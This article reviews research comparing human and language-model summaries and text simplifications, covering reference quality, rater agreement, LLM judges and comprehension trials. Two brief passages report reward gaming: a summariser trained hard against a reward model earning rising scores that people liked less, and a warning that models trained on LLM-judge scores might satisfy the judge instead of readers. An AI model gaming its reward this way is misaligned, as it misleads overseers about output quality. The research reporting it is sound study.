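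| Summary | CNN/DailyMail: faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance | XSum: faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, five references as examples | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |

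The opening of a news story usually gives names, places and numbers that the rest of the story doesn't need to repeat. XSum's creators removed that opening from each article, so a true summary sentence could look invented when compared with the remaining text. The 0.37 for XSum therefore doesn't mean that BBC journalists get most of their facts wrong.

Models shown reference summaries also seem to learn to state facts that aren't in the article. When Zhang and colleagues showed Instruct Davinci five XSum references, its faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77. Its coherence rose, so it learned something useful about style from the examples.

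Poor references also make automatic scores misleading. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures word overlap with a reference. On XSum, ROUGE-L, one version of the score, had a rank correlation of −0.27 with the workers' faithfulness ratings, so systems whose summaries were closer to the references tended to be rated less faithful. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation was 0.54.

The CNN/DailyMail reference summaries have problems too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters scored them lower than a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. On a 7-point scale for overall quality, the references averaged 5.54 and the copied sentences 6.23. The copied text was about 50% longer, but it still scored 5.68 after an adjustment for length.

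In 20 of 143 comparisons, the raters preferred the copied sentences to the reference summary by at least three points. Stiennon and colleagues checked those 20 references and found that 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information not in the article. Highlights are often written for people who have already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the highlights of an article about a £140,000 handbag don't name Hermès until the third sentence, which would matter much less under a headline.

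### Paying freelancers to write the summaries

Zhang and colleagues then hired six freelancers who had written blog posts, product descriptions or similar texts and had done well on a five-article test. They summarised 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words each, as if for a news newsletter. Each article went to three writers, who earned $4 per summary for an estimated 12 to 15 minutes of work. For XSum, the writers received the full article, including its opening.

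Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 of the new summaries. The table compares these ratings with averages from the earlier round.

| Summary | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Stock references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |

The model scores higher than the stock references by 0.34 on faithfulness, 0.67 on coherence and 0.95 on relevance. It scores higher than the freelancers' summaries by 0.05 on faithfulness and 0.14 on relevance, but lower by 0.13 on coherence. The model's scores are identical in both comparisons, so its large lead over the stock references came from the choice of human text. However, the ratings come from separate rounds, so small differences mean little.

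To compare model and human summaries directly, Zhang and colleagues generated new model summaries of about the same length as the human ones. Instruct Davinci tended to exceed word limits, so they asked it for 25 words. Its summaries averaged 52 words, compared with 53 for the freelancers' summaries.

The model's summaries kept closer to the article's wording than the freelancers' did. About 92% of the words in the model's summaries also occurred in the article, compared with 81% for the freelancers. The average copied passage was 12.1 words long in the model's summaries and 2.07 in the freelancers'. In ten pairs the researchers analysed by hand, the freelancers reworded and generalised more and never copied a whole sentence, though nobody had told them to use their own words.

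Six raters then compared the same 100 pairs without knowing who had written each text, and could call a pair equal. Overall, they preferred the two sides equally often. They also found little difference in the number of facts, and judged the more heavily reworded summaries more informative 51.1% of the time.

Although the overall split was even, Zhang and colleagues found that individual raters had stable preferences, some for the model and some for the freelancers. Agreement on overall preference was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.07). One rater, who had also been a writer in the experiment and reworded heavily, still preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. The researchers see this as a gap between how people write and what they like to read. This is plausible, but 57 out of 100 could easily be chance.

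If tastes differ this much, the result depends on who is on the panel. Suppose half of all readers choose the model's summary 65% of the time and the other half choose it 35% of the time. A panel of six has a 34% chance of including at least four readers who favour the model. With exactly four, the model would win about 55% of 600 judgments, which would look statistically significant if the judgments were treated as independent. Correcting this would take more raters rather than more articles.

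The experiment supports the claim that, in these raters' opinion, a 2022 model summarised news about as well as these freelancers. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better against the same writers. The freelancers were not professional abstractors or news editors, so the experiment doesn't show how a model compares with those professionals.

### What counts as a hallucination in a human summary

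Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) reached a much stronger conclusion in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. They collected 50 recent items for each of five tasks and had two graduate students per task compare summaries in pairs. The students preferred the summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the human ones on every task. But Pu and colleagues built their human references in the same way as existing datasets such as CNN/DailyMail, so most were the kind of text that had been rated so poorly earlier.

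They also had annotators mark hallucinations, which include both statements that conflict with the source and facts that the source doesn't contain. The table shows the totals, with the number of added facts calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | GPT-4: all | GPT-4: added facts | Human: all | Human: added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, one article | 8 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| News, several articles | 5 | 2 | 62 | 45 |
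| English news summarised in Chinese | 16 | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| Computer code | 9 | 3 | 46 | 41 |

The human summaries contain 151 hallucinations and GPT-4's contain 43. Without the added facts, the totals fall to 44 and 26, so added facts explain much of the gap but not all of it. On multi-article news, the human summaries still have 17 conflicts to GPT-4's three, while on code they have five to GPT-4's six. The counts aren't adjusted for length, and a longer summary has more room for errors.

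A fact that appears in a summary but not in its source may well be true. One source article says that a death at a Disneyland parking structure was the second such incident in "the last several months". The human summary says "three months", which the annotators counted as a hallucination. The journalist who wrote the summary may have made a mistake or may have known the date of the earlier death. Likewise, a programmer describing code may know its purpose even if the code doesn't show it.

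Whether an addition is an error also depends on the task. GPT-3.5 added the name of Romania's president to a simplification, where it was a helpful explanation, but in a summary the same addition would count as a hallucination because the name was not in the source.

The Chinese summaries give some reason to doubt the classification. Their human versions are partly machine-written, because they are the English single-article references translated with Google Translate and corrected by a linguistics student. Translation could explain why conflicts rose from five to ten, but it shouldn't remove facts that are missing from the article, and these fell from eight to five. The annotators may have separated the two categories differently, or the student may have corrected some of the added facts.

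Requiring a model to add nothing to the source is reasonable, because readers can't easily tell a well-informed addition from an invented one. A fair comparison would hold human writers to the same rule. The freelancers in the earlier experiment summarised articles they were given, and workers judged 93% of their summaries faithful. So the hallucination counts show that stock references are unsuitable for testing faithfulness, but they don't show that people invent facts more often than GPT-4 when asked to summarise a text.

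### Human summaries in preference training

Researchers have also used human summaries as the standard for trained models to exceed. Stiennon and colleagues took Reddit posts that included the poster's own short summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

They first trained a model to imitate the posters' summaries. Paid raters then compared pairs of summaries, some by people and some by models, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each summary a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

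P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

A summary that scores 0.5 higher than another should win about 62% of the time. The researchers shifted the scores so that the posters' summaries averaged zero, which made human writing the reference point of the scale.

Finally, they trained the summariser to maximise

reward = r(summary) − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model).

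The second term penalises summaries that the original model would have been unlikely to write. If the penalty is too weak, the summariser can produce text that gets a high score from the reward model but that people don't like.

Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. For the best model, with 6.7 billion parameters, it was still about 65% after an adjustment for the model's longer summaries. Of that model's summaries, 45% received full marks for overall quality, compared with 23% of the posters' summaries.

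The posters, however, were writing for people who had the post in front of them, while the raters judged how well a summary would inform someone who couldn't read the post. In one example, a young man asks for advice about a date at the beach. His TL;DR says he is "terrified", but his post says only that he is nervous, excited and "a bit scared". A rater could reasonably call the TL;DR inaccurate, even though the poster knows best how he feels.

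Even so, the posters' summaries were useful as a fixed point of comparison. As Stiennon and colleagues trained harder against an early reward model, the scores it predicted kept rising, but raters eventually preferred the new summaries to the posters' less and less often. The reward model's scores alone would not have revealed this decline.

Researchers still use the TL;DR task, but some no longer compare model outputs with the human-written summaries. In *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o compares the outputs of different models on samples of 50 posts. This can show which training method produces summaries that GPT-4o rates higher, but not whether any of the models writes better summaries than the posters.

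### When the judge is a language model

LLM judges may favour machine text, which matters most when they compare it with human writing. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, had GPT-4 draw up evaluation steps from a list of criteria and then rate each summary from 1 to 5. Because models tend to give whole numbers, which produces many ties, they weighted each possible score by its probability:

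score = Σ p(s) × s.

If GPT-4 gives a summary a 4 in 15 of 20 attempts and a 3 in the other five, the summary's score is the average, 3.75. On a standard set of news summaries, these scores correlated with human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.17 for ROUGE-L.

Liu and colleagues then applied G-Eval to the freelance-writer data. They divided the pairs into those where people had preferred the human summary, those where they had preferred the model's, and ties. G-Eval gave the model's summaries a higher average score in all three groups. Its scores did track human opinion to some extent, since the human summaries scored higher in the group where people had preferred them.

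The researchers suggest that a model may apply the same idea of quality when it writes and when it judges. They also note that the raters barely agreed, so a "human preference" for one text may be a matter of taste. But low agreement alone doesn't explain why G-Eval favored the same kind of summary in every group when the raters overall were evenly split.

Two other known biases, summary order and length, are unlikely explanations. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023) found that GPT-4 tended to favour the second of two summaries, especially when they were similar in quality, and that length could also affect its scores. But G-Eval rates summaries one at a time, and the human and model summaries had nearly the same average length. A preference for copied wording is harder to rule out, since the model's summaries contained much longer copied passages. One could test this by having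 people write summaries with as much copied text as the model's.

The bias could grow if developers used such scores as a training reward. Liu and colleagues warn that models might then learn to satisfy their own criteria instead of those of human readers.

### The 84% claim and references written by models

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, state that people prefer model summaries to those by "freelance authors" up to 84% of the time. They cite Pu and colleagues, who didn't use freelance authors. The freelancers took part in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which ended in a tie.

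The 84% is presumably one of the win rates that Pu and colleagues show in a chart. They tested three GPT models on five tasks, which gives 15 comparisons between a model and the human references, and "up to" refers to the highest win rate. Each comparison used 50 items and two judges. The figure may be accurate for one model on one task, but the judges preferred the model's summaries to the dataset's reference summaries, not to summaries by writers hired to summarise.

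Xu and colleagues use the claim to support replacing human references with model-written ones. They had Qwen1.5-72B and Llama 2 70B write two-sentence summaries of 2,000 news articles, then scored 19 small language models by how similar their summaries were to these. To check the method, they compared automatic scores with existing human ratings of various systems. The table shows the rank correlations for the XSum articles that Zhang and colleagues used.

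| Score and quality rated | Stock references | Qwen references | Llama 2 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, relevance | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore, relevance | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| ROUGE-L, coherence | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore, coherence | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Model-written references were much better for ranking systems by relevance but worse for ranking them by coherence. This fits the earlier ratings, in which the XSum references were fairly coherent but not very relevant. References seem most useful for judging the qualities they have themselves.

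Which model writes the references can also affect the results. The two best small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini, have almost the same average BERTScore across the four datasets when Qwen writes the references (74.1 and 74.0), but Llama 3.2 leads 74.7 to 74.0 when Llama 2 writes them. This could be because related models write alike, but a small Qwen model gained about as much as Llama 3.2 did from the switch to Llama 2's references.

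Xu and colleagues averaged the results from both sets to reduce such effects, and they acknowledge that a small model could get an undeserved high score by repeating a reference's mistake. Averaging won't help if both models that wrote the references share a habit that people don't have. They also compared the model-written references only with stock ones, which are easy to improve on. The freelancers' summaries, which Zhang and colleagues have made public, would be a harder test.

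## Testing whether readers understand the human or the machine version better

People can say a text is easy to understand without having understood it. The readers in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* mostly found GPT-4o-mini's drafts easier to understand than the sources, but nobody asked them what the drafts meant.

A comprehension test gives each reader one version of a text and asks questions about its content. Researchers usually assign the versions at random, so that the groups are likely to have similar reading ability, and then compare the groups' scores. A group that reads a human-written version provides the human baseline. Nobody should read two versions of the same text, because they could remember answers from the first.

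### What the questions detect and what they miss

In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) used 60 passages from newspaper articles that a language-learning website had also published in an elementary version. Each of 112 native English speakers read six passages, either in the original, in the human simplification or in the output of one of nine systems, and answered three multiple-choice questions on each.

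One of the wrong answers to each question is a plausible misreading of the relevant part of the passage. The other two reflect a poorer understanding or none at all. Agrawal and Carpuat added a fifth option for readers who thought the passage didn't support the question or any of the answers. The table shows some of the results, with the last column calculated from the published shares of the other answers.

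| Version | Correct | Plausible misreading | Marked unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| Human simplification | 77.2% | 5.6% | 14.4% |
| MUSS, trained on simplification pairs | 76.1% | 6.7% | 13.9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 74.4% | 9.4% | 15.0% |
| Keep It Simple | 20.5% | 7.2% | 64.5% |

Keep It Simple, a system trained without human simplifications, cut the passages to about half their length, and people who read its versions could answer few of the questions. The other differences are small. People who read ChatGPT's versions answered five fewer of the 180 questions correctly than people who read the human simplifications. That is a difference of about three percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine, so the test can't show which of the two preserved more of the meaning.

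Readers marked 14% of questions unanswerable for MUSS, about as many for the human simplification, and 12% for the original, which can't have lost any meaning. Agrawal and Carpuat take the 14% as evidence that even the best system loses some of the meaning, but some of the questions require difficult inferences, and readers who are unsure may also choose this option. Without the two human-written versions for comparison, all of the 14% would seem to come from meaning the system lost.

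The original also got the highest score, so the copy baseline would have come first. Native speakers could already read these articles, so the test measured whether the rewrites preserved the information, not whether they made the text easier. Agrawal and Carpuat had asked ChatGPT for a version that non-native speakers could easily understand. Its output had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 10.5, the same as the original, while the human simplification had 7.4. ChatGPT may have failed to simplify the text, but this didn't lower its score with these readers.

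A comprehension test also can't detect the loss of a detail that no question covers. One passage describes a program that would use drones to inspect "pipelines, telephone lines, bridges and so on", and the simplified version leaves out the pipelines. Readers of both versions can answer the question about the program, because "facilities like bridges and telephone lines" is accepted as an answer. The original also says that an off-the-shelf drone will crash if it loses radio contact, while the simplified version says this of drones in general. The test doesn't detect that change either, because the question is about "a typical drone".

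In 70% of the passages, the parts needed to answer Agrawal and Carpuat's three questions make up at least 60% of the text. A test with one or two questions on a long document would leave much more of the text untested. Whoever writes the questions therefore decides which omissions count, much as a rater does when judging whether a deletion matters.

Comprehension scores can also help check the automatic metrics. Across the nine systems, the rank correlation with the share of correct answers was 0.73 for SARI and 0.31 for BERTScore. SARI may therefore be better at ranking whole systems than its poor record on single outputs suggests, although nine systems is a small sample and one of them, Keep It Simple, is easy to rank.

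Agrawal and Carpuat also tried replacing the readers with a question-answering program. Its ranking of the systems was close to the human one (0.84), but it couldn't distinguish systems of similar quality. Unlike the native speakers, the program did better on the human simplification than on the original, so what makes a text difficult is apparently different for the program than for them.

### Readers who find the source difficult

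Some tests have recruited people who struggle with the original text. In a 1993 experiment that Agrawal and Carpuat describe, Long and Ross tested 483 Japanese students of English. Students who read a version that people had simplified or expanded with explanations answered more questions correctly than those who read the original.

The evidence on machine simplification is less clear. In 2014, Angrosh and colleagues gave non-native readers news summaries simplified by people or programs and found no significant differences in comprehension. The programs may have been as good as the people, but Agrawal and Carpuat point out that the programs also removed content, which could have made some questions unanswerable.

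In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024) tested 18 people with intellectual disabilities and 18 without. The second group were mostly current or former students. Participants read 12 German texts on a tablet, some in the original, some simplified by trained experts and some by mBART, a language model the researchers had fine-tuned on such expert simplifications. After each text, they rated its difficulty and answered four questions about it, with the text still available.

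Good readers and easy questions can distort a comparison between versions. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each version with a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

log-odds of a correct answer = average + reader's ability − question's difficulty − version's difficulty.

For readers without disabilities, the expert versions were easier than the machine versions by 0.49 to 2.01 units (95% credible interval). At the middle of that range, a reader who answered 90% of the questions correctly with the machine version would answer about 97% correctly with the expert version. The machine versions were, if anything, slightly harder than the originals. This group answered 92.8% of all questions correctly. Everyone got 25 of the 48 questions right, so those questions could not be used to compare the texts.

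Readers with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. For them, too, the expert versions were the easiest, but the machine versions came second and the originals last, and the differences were smaller. Some participants moved through the text at thousands of words per minute, which means they skipped it. If a third of the answers in every version were guesses, the measured difference between versions would shrink by a third. The difference among participants who actually read the text may therefore be larger than the one measured for the whole group.

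Ratings alone would have given a different result. The readers with disabilities rated the machine versions slightly easier than the originals, but their ratings distinguished the expert versions from the originals less well than the other three measures did. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that the machine versions looked like the simplified texts these readers already knew, and consider comprehension questions the most reliable measure for this group.

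The comprehension scores measure how well readers understood the information that mBART kept, and they don't count everything it left out. Of the 48 questions, 36 asked about details. For nine of those, or a quarter, the correct answer based on the machine version was that the information did not appear in the text. Säuberli and colleagues excluded these answers to avoid giving the system credit for its own omissions. mBART is also much weaker than current language models, so the gap between the expert and machine versions is weak evidence of what a 2026 model would achieve.

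### The Split trial and the meaning of "no difference"

A randomised, double-blind trial at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia tested human and machine text on patients with a personal interest in the subject. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 133 women and men with non-metastatic breast cancer read plain-language summaries of Cochrane reviews. Sixty-seven received the original Croatian summaries and 66 received Croatian summaries written by ChatGPT-4o. Everyone read about exercise during treatment and about psychological support.

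The main outcome was how strongly patients intended to use the treatment described, rated from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured comprehension, trust in the text, clarity and confidence in the decision. The results, which appeared in October 2026, showed no statistically significant overall difference on any of the five measures.

That alone does not show that the two versions work equally well, because "no significant difference" means only that zero is one of the differences compatible with the data. If the patients' scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the 95% margin of error for the difference between groups of this size is about 8.5 points, so the trial could easily miss a true difference of 5.

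To claim equivalence, researchers have to choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and show that the true difference is probably smaller. They usually do this with two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the machine version is worse by more than this margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. With the usual 5% threshold, both tests are significant when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions.

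If the two groups in the example had the same average, the 90% interval would run from about −7 to +7, which supports equivalence within 10 points but not within 5. If the averages differed by 4 points, the interval would run from about −3 to +11, which supports neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 10 points.

In Split, the equivalence tests succeeded for intention, comprehension, trust and clarity. They failed for confidence, where the results showed neither a difference nor equivalence. The researchers added these tests after the trial and call them exploratory. The tests are weaker evidence for this reason, because the results can influence a margin chosen after the data are collected.

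The overall averages also hide differences between the topics. The version's effect on comprehension, intention and confidence depended on the topic, and patients were significantly more confident after reading ChatGPT-4o's summary on psychological support than after reading the original. If one version is 5 points better on one topic and 5 points worse on another, the average difference is zero even though the versions differ on both topics. Two topics are too few to show how ChatGPT-4o's summaries would compare on a third.

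The human baseline also has limits. The Croatian originals are probably translations from English, so the patients were probably comparing ChatGPT-4o's text with the combined work of a writer and a translator. Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025), in *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, note that Cochrane's summaries are often harder to read than recommended for the general public. A tie with these summaries is encouraging, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT-4o can match the best human writing.

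### A larger trial with a planned margin

Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) planned in advance the test they report in *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Which works better*, describes it as a non-inferiority trial, which tests only whether the new version is worse by more than a set margin. Devane, Pope and colleagues (2025) also published a protocol in July, two months before collecting the data.

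The researchers randomly assigned 465 adults to read either three published Cochrane summaries or three that ChatGPT had helped to write, and analysed the answers of 453. The average comprehension score was 88.9% for the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0% for the human ones. The 95% interval for the difference was about two percentage points either way, well within the allowed margin of 10 points. That margin was generous, since a fall from 89% to 79% would nearly double the wrong answers, but the result would also have been within a much stricter one.

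The same trial shows why a non-significant difference isn't enough to establish that the machine version is no worse. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade was 8.20 for the AI-assisted summaries and 8.38 for the human ones, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.72). But the confidence interval extended to the AI-assisted summaries being 1.72 grades harder, beyond the margin of 1.0, so the researchers could not claim non-inferiority. Hundreds of people had answered the comprehension questions, but there were only three summaries of each kind to score for readability.

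People had checked the summaries and corrected numerical errors in ChatGPT's drafts, so the trial doesn't show how well readers would have understood the uncorrected text, or how many would have believed the wrong numbers. The participants also rated their own English at 7 out of 10 or higher. Scores were near 90%, which left little room for one version to score higher than the other, and a difference might have appeared among weaker readers.

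Assessors had shown a clearer preference when judging similar summaries. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, they preferred ChatGPT-4o's version for submission 64% of the time. The two trials used different texts and readers, so their results don't contradict each other, but a clear preference doesn't necessarily mean that readers learn more.

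### When the control is the unsimplified source

Many comprehension tests compare the machine version only with the source. Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, did this in two studies in Turin. They invented a hospital discharge letter for each study and had GPT-4 rewrite it in simpler language, with clearer organisation and explanations. Participants received one version or the other depending on whether their age was odd or even.

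Among 341 adults recruited through social media, the median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 for GPT-4's version and 2 for the original. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 and 3 out of 6. In the first study, the rewrite helped people with no healthcare background most. Their median was 3.5 with GPT-4's letter and 1 with the original. People with a healthcare background had medians of 4 and 3.

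This improvement would not have shown up in a readability score. GPT-4's letter in the first study scored 48.6 on the Gulpease index, an Italian measure on which higher scores mean easier text, and the original scored 49.9. The benefit may have come from the explanations and the new order, which such formulas don't measure. The rewrite did not significantly help people find the date of their follow-up appointment, perhaps because a date needs no simplifying.

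The difference is large, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with a person. The gain over the source has two parts:

machine − source = (machine − human rewrite) + (human rewrite − source).

Bert and colleagues measured only the left-hand side. If a nurse had written a letter from the same instructions, readers might have scored 3 or 5 on it, which would make the first term positive or negative, respectively. Säuberli and colleagues included both controls, so they could separate the two parts. For readers without disabilities, the machine did not achieve the gain that the experts did.

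*Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* (Xi, 2026) reviews work by Kumar and colleagues that has the same limit. Patients, especially those with limited health literacy, understood their clinical notes better after a language model had put them into plain language. This is a good reason to offer such a version to patients who would otherwise get only the notes, but no reason to replace a person who already writes one.

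*Translating Legalese* (2023) reports an experiment in which 120 people read about court cases, either in a short summary by legal professionals or in one GPT-4 wrote for a seventh-grade reading level. If the professionals wrote for a more educated public, a better score for GPT-4 could be due to the reading level it was told to use. The two questions were also coarse. One asked which of five areas of law the case concerned, and the other had only two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time.

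Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) describes a Spanish collection of 50 medical reports that could support a better comparison. Accessibility experts wrote three plain-language versions of each report. The researchers used them to train and score models, and found that the models sometimes removed clinical details that patients need. Patients could read either an expert's version or a model's, then answer questions about those details. Their answers would show whether the details survived and whether patients understood them.

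### The Stony Brook discharge summaries

According to Spangler (2026), in *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better*, physicians in a Stony Brook University study compared discharge summaries by GPT-5.2 and by doctors for 60 cases, and preferred GPT-5.2's 95% of the time. The study has no reported test of whether readers understood the summaries. The headline called the documents care plans, but they are reports that hospital doctors write for the clinicians who take over a patient's care, not instructions for the patient.

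The paper appeared in the journal *Digital Medicine* in October. The university's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, also presents the result as a preference among physician reviewers. The reviewers judged GPT-5.2's summaries easier to understand and easier to explain to patients, with fewer clinically relevant omissions, and saw no significant difference in potential harm. Physicians are well placed to notice a missing diagnosis, but their view that a text would be easy to explain to patients is a prediction, and the published results don't include patients' answers to any questions.

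Even as a comparison of opinions, the 95% figure depends on the cases and the model. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, which covered 100 hospital stays, reviewers liked the two kinds of summary equally. They gave the model's summaries a higher score for potential harm (0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7), though both scores were low. The Stony Brook study used a newer model and concentrated on long hospital stays, where a doctor has weeks of notes and little time to read them. To test which kind of summary helps the next clinician understand the patient's case better, researchers could give each clinician one of the two and ask what treatment the patient had received and what should happen next.
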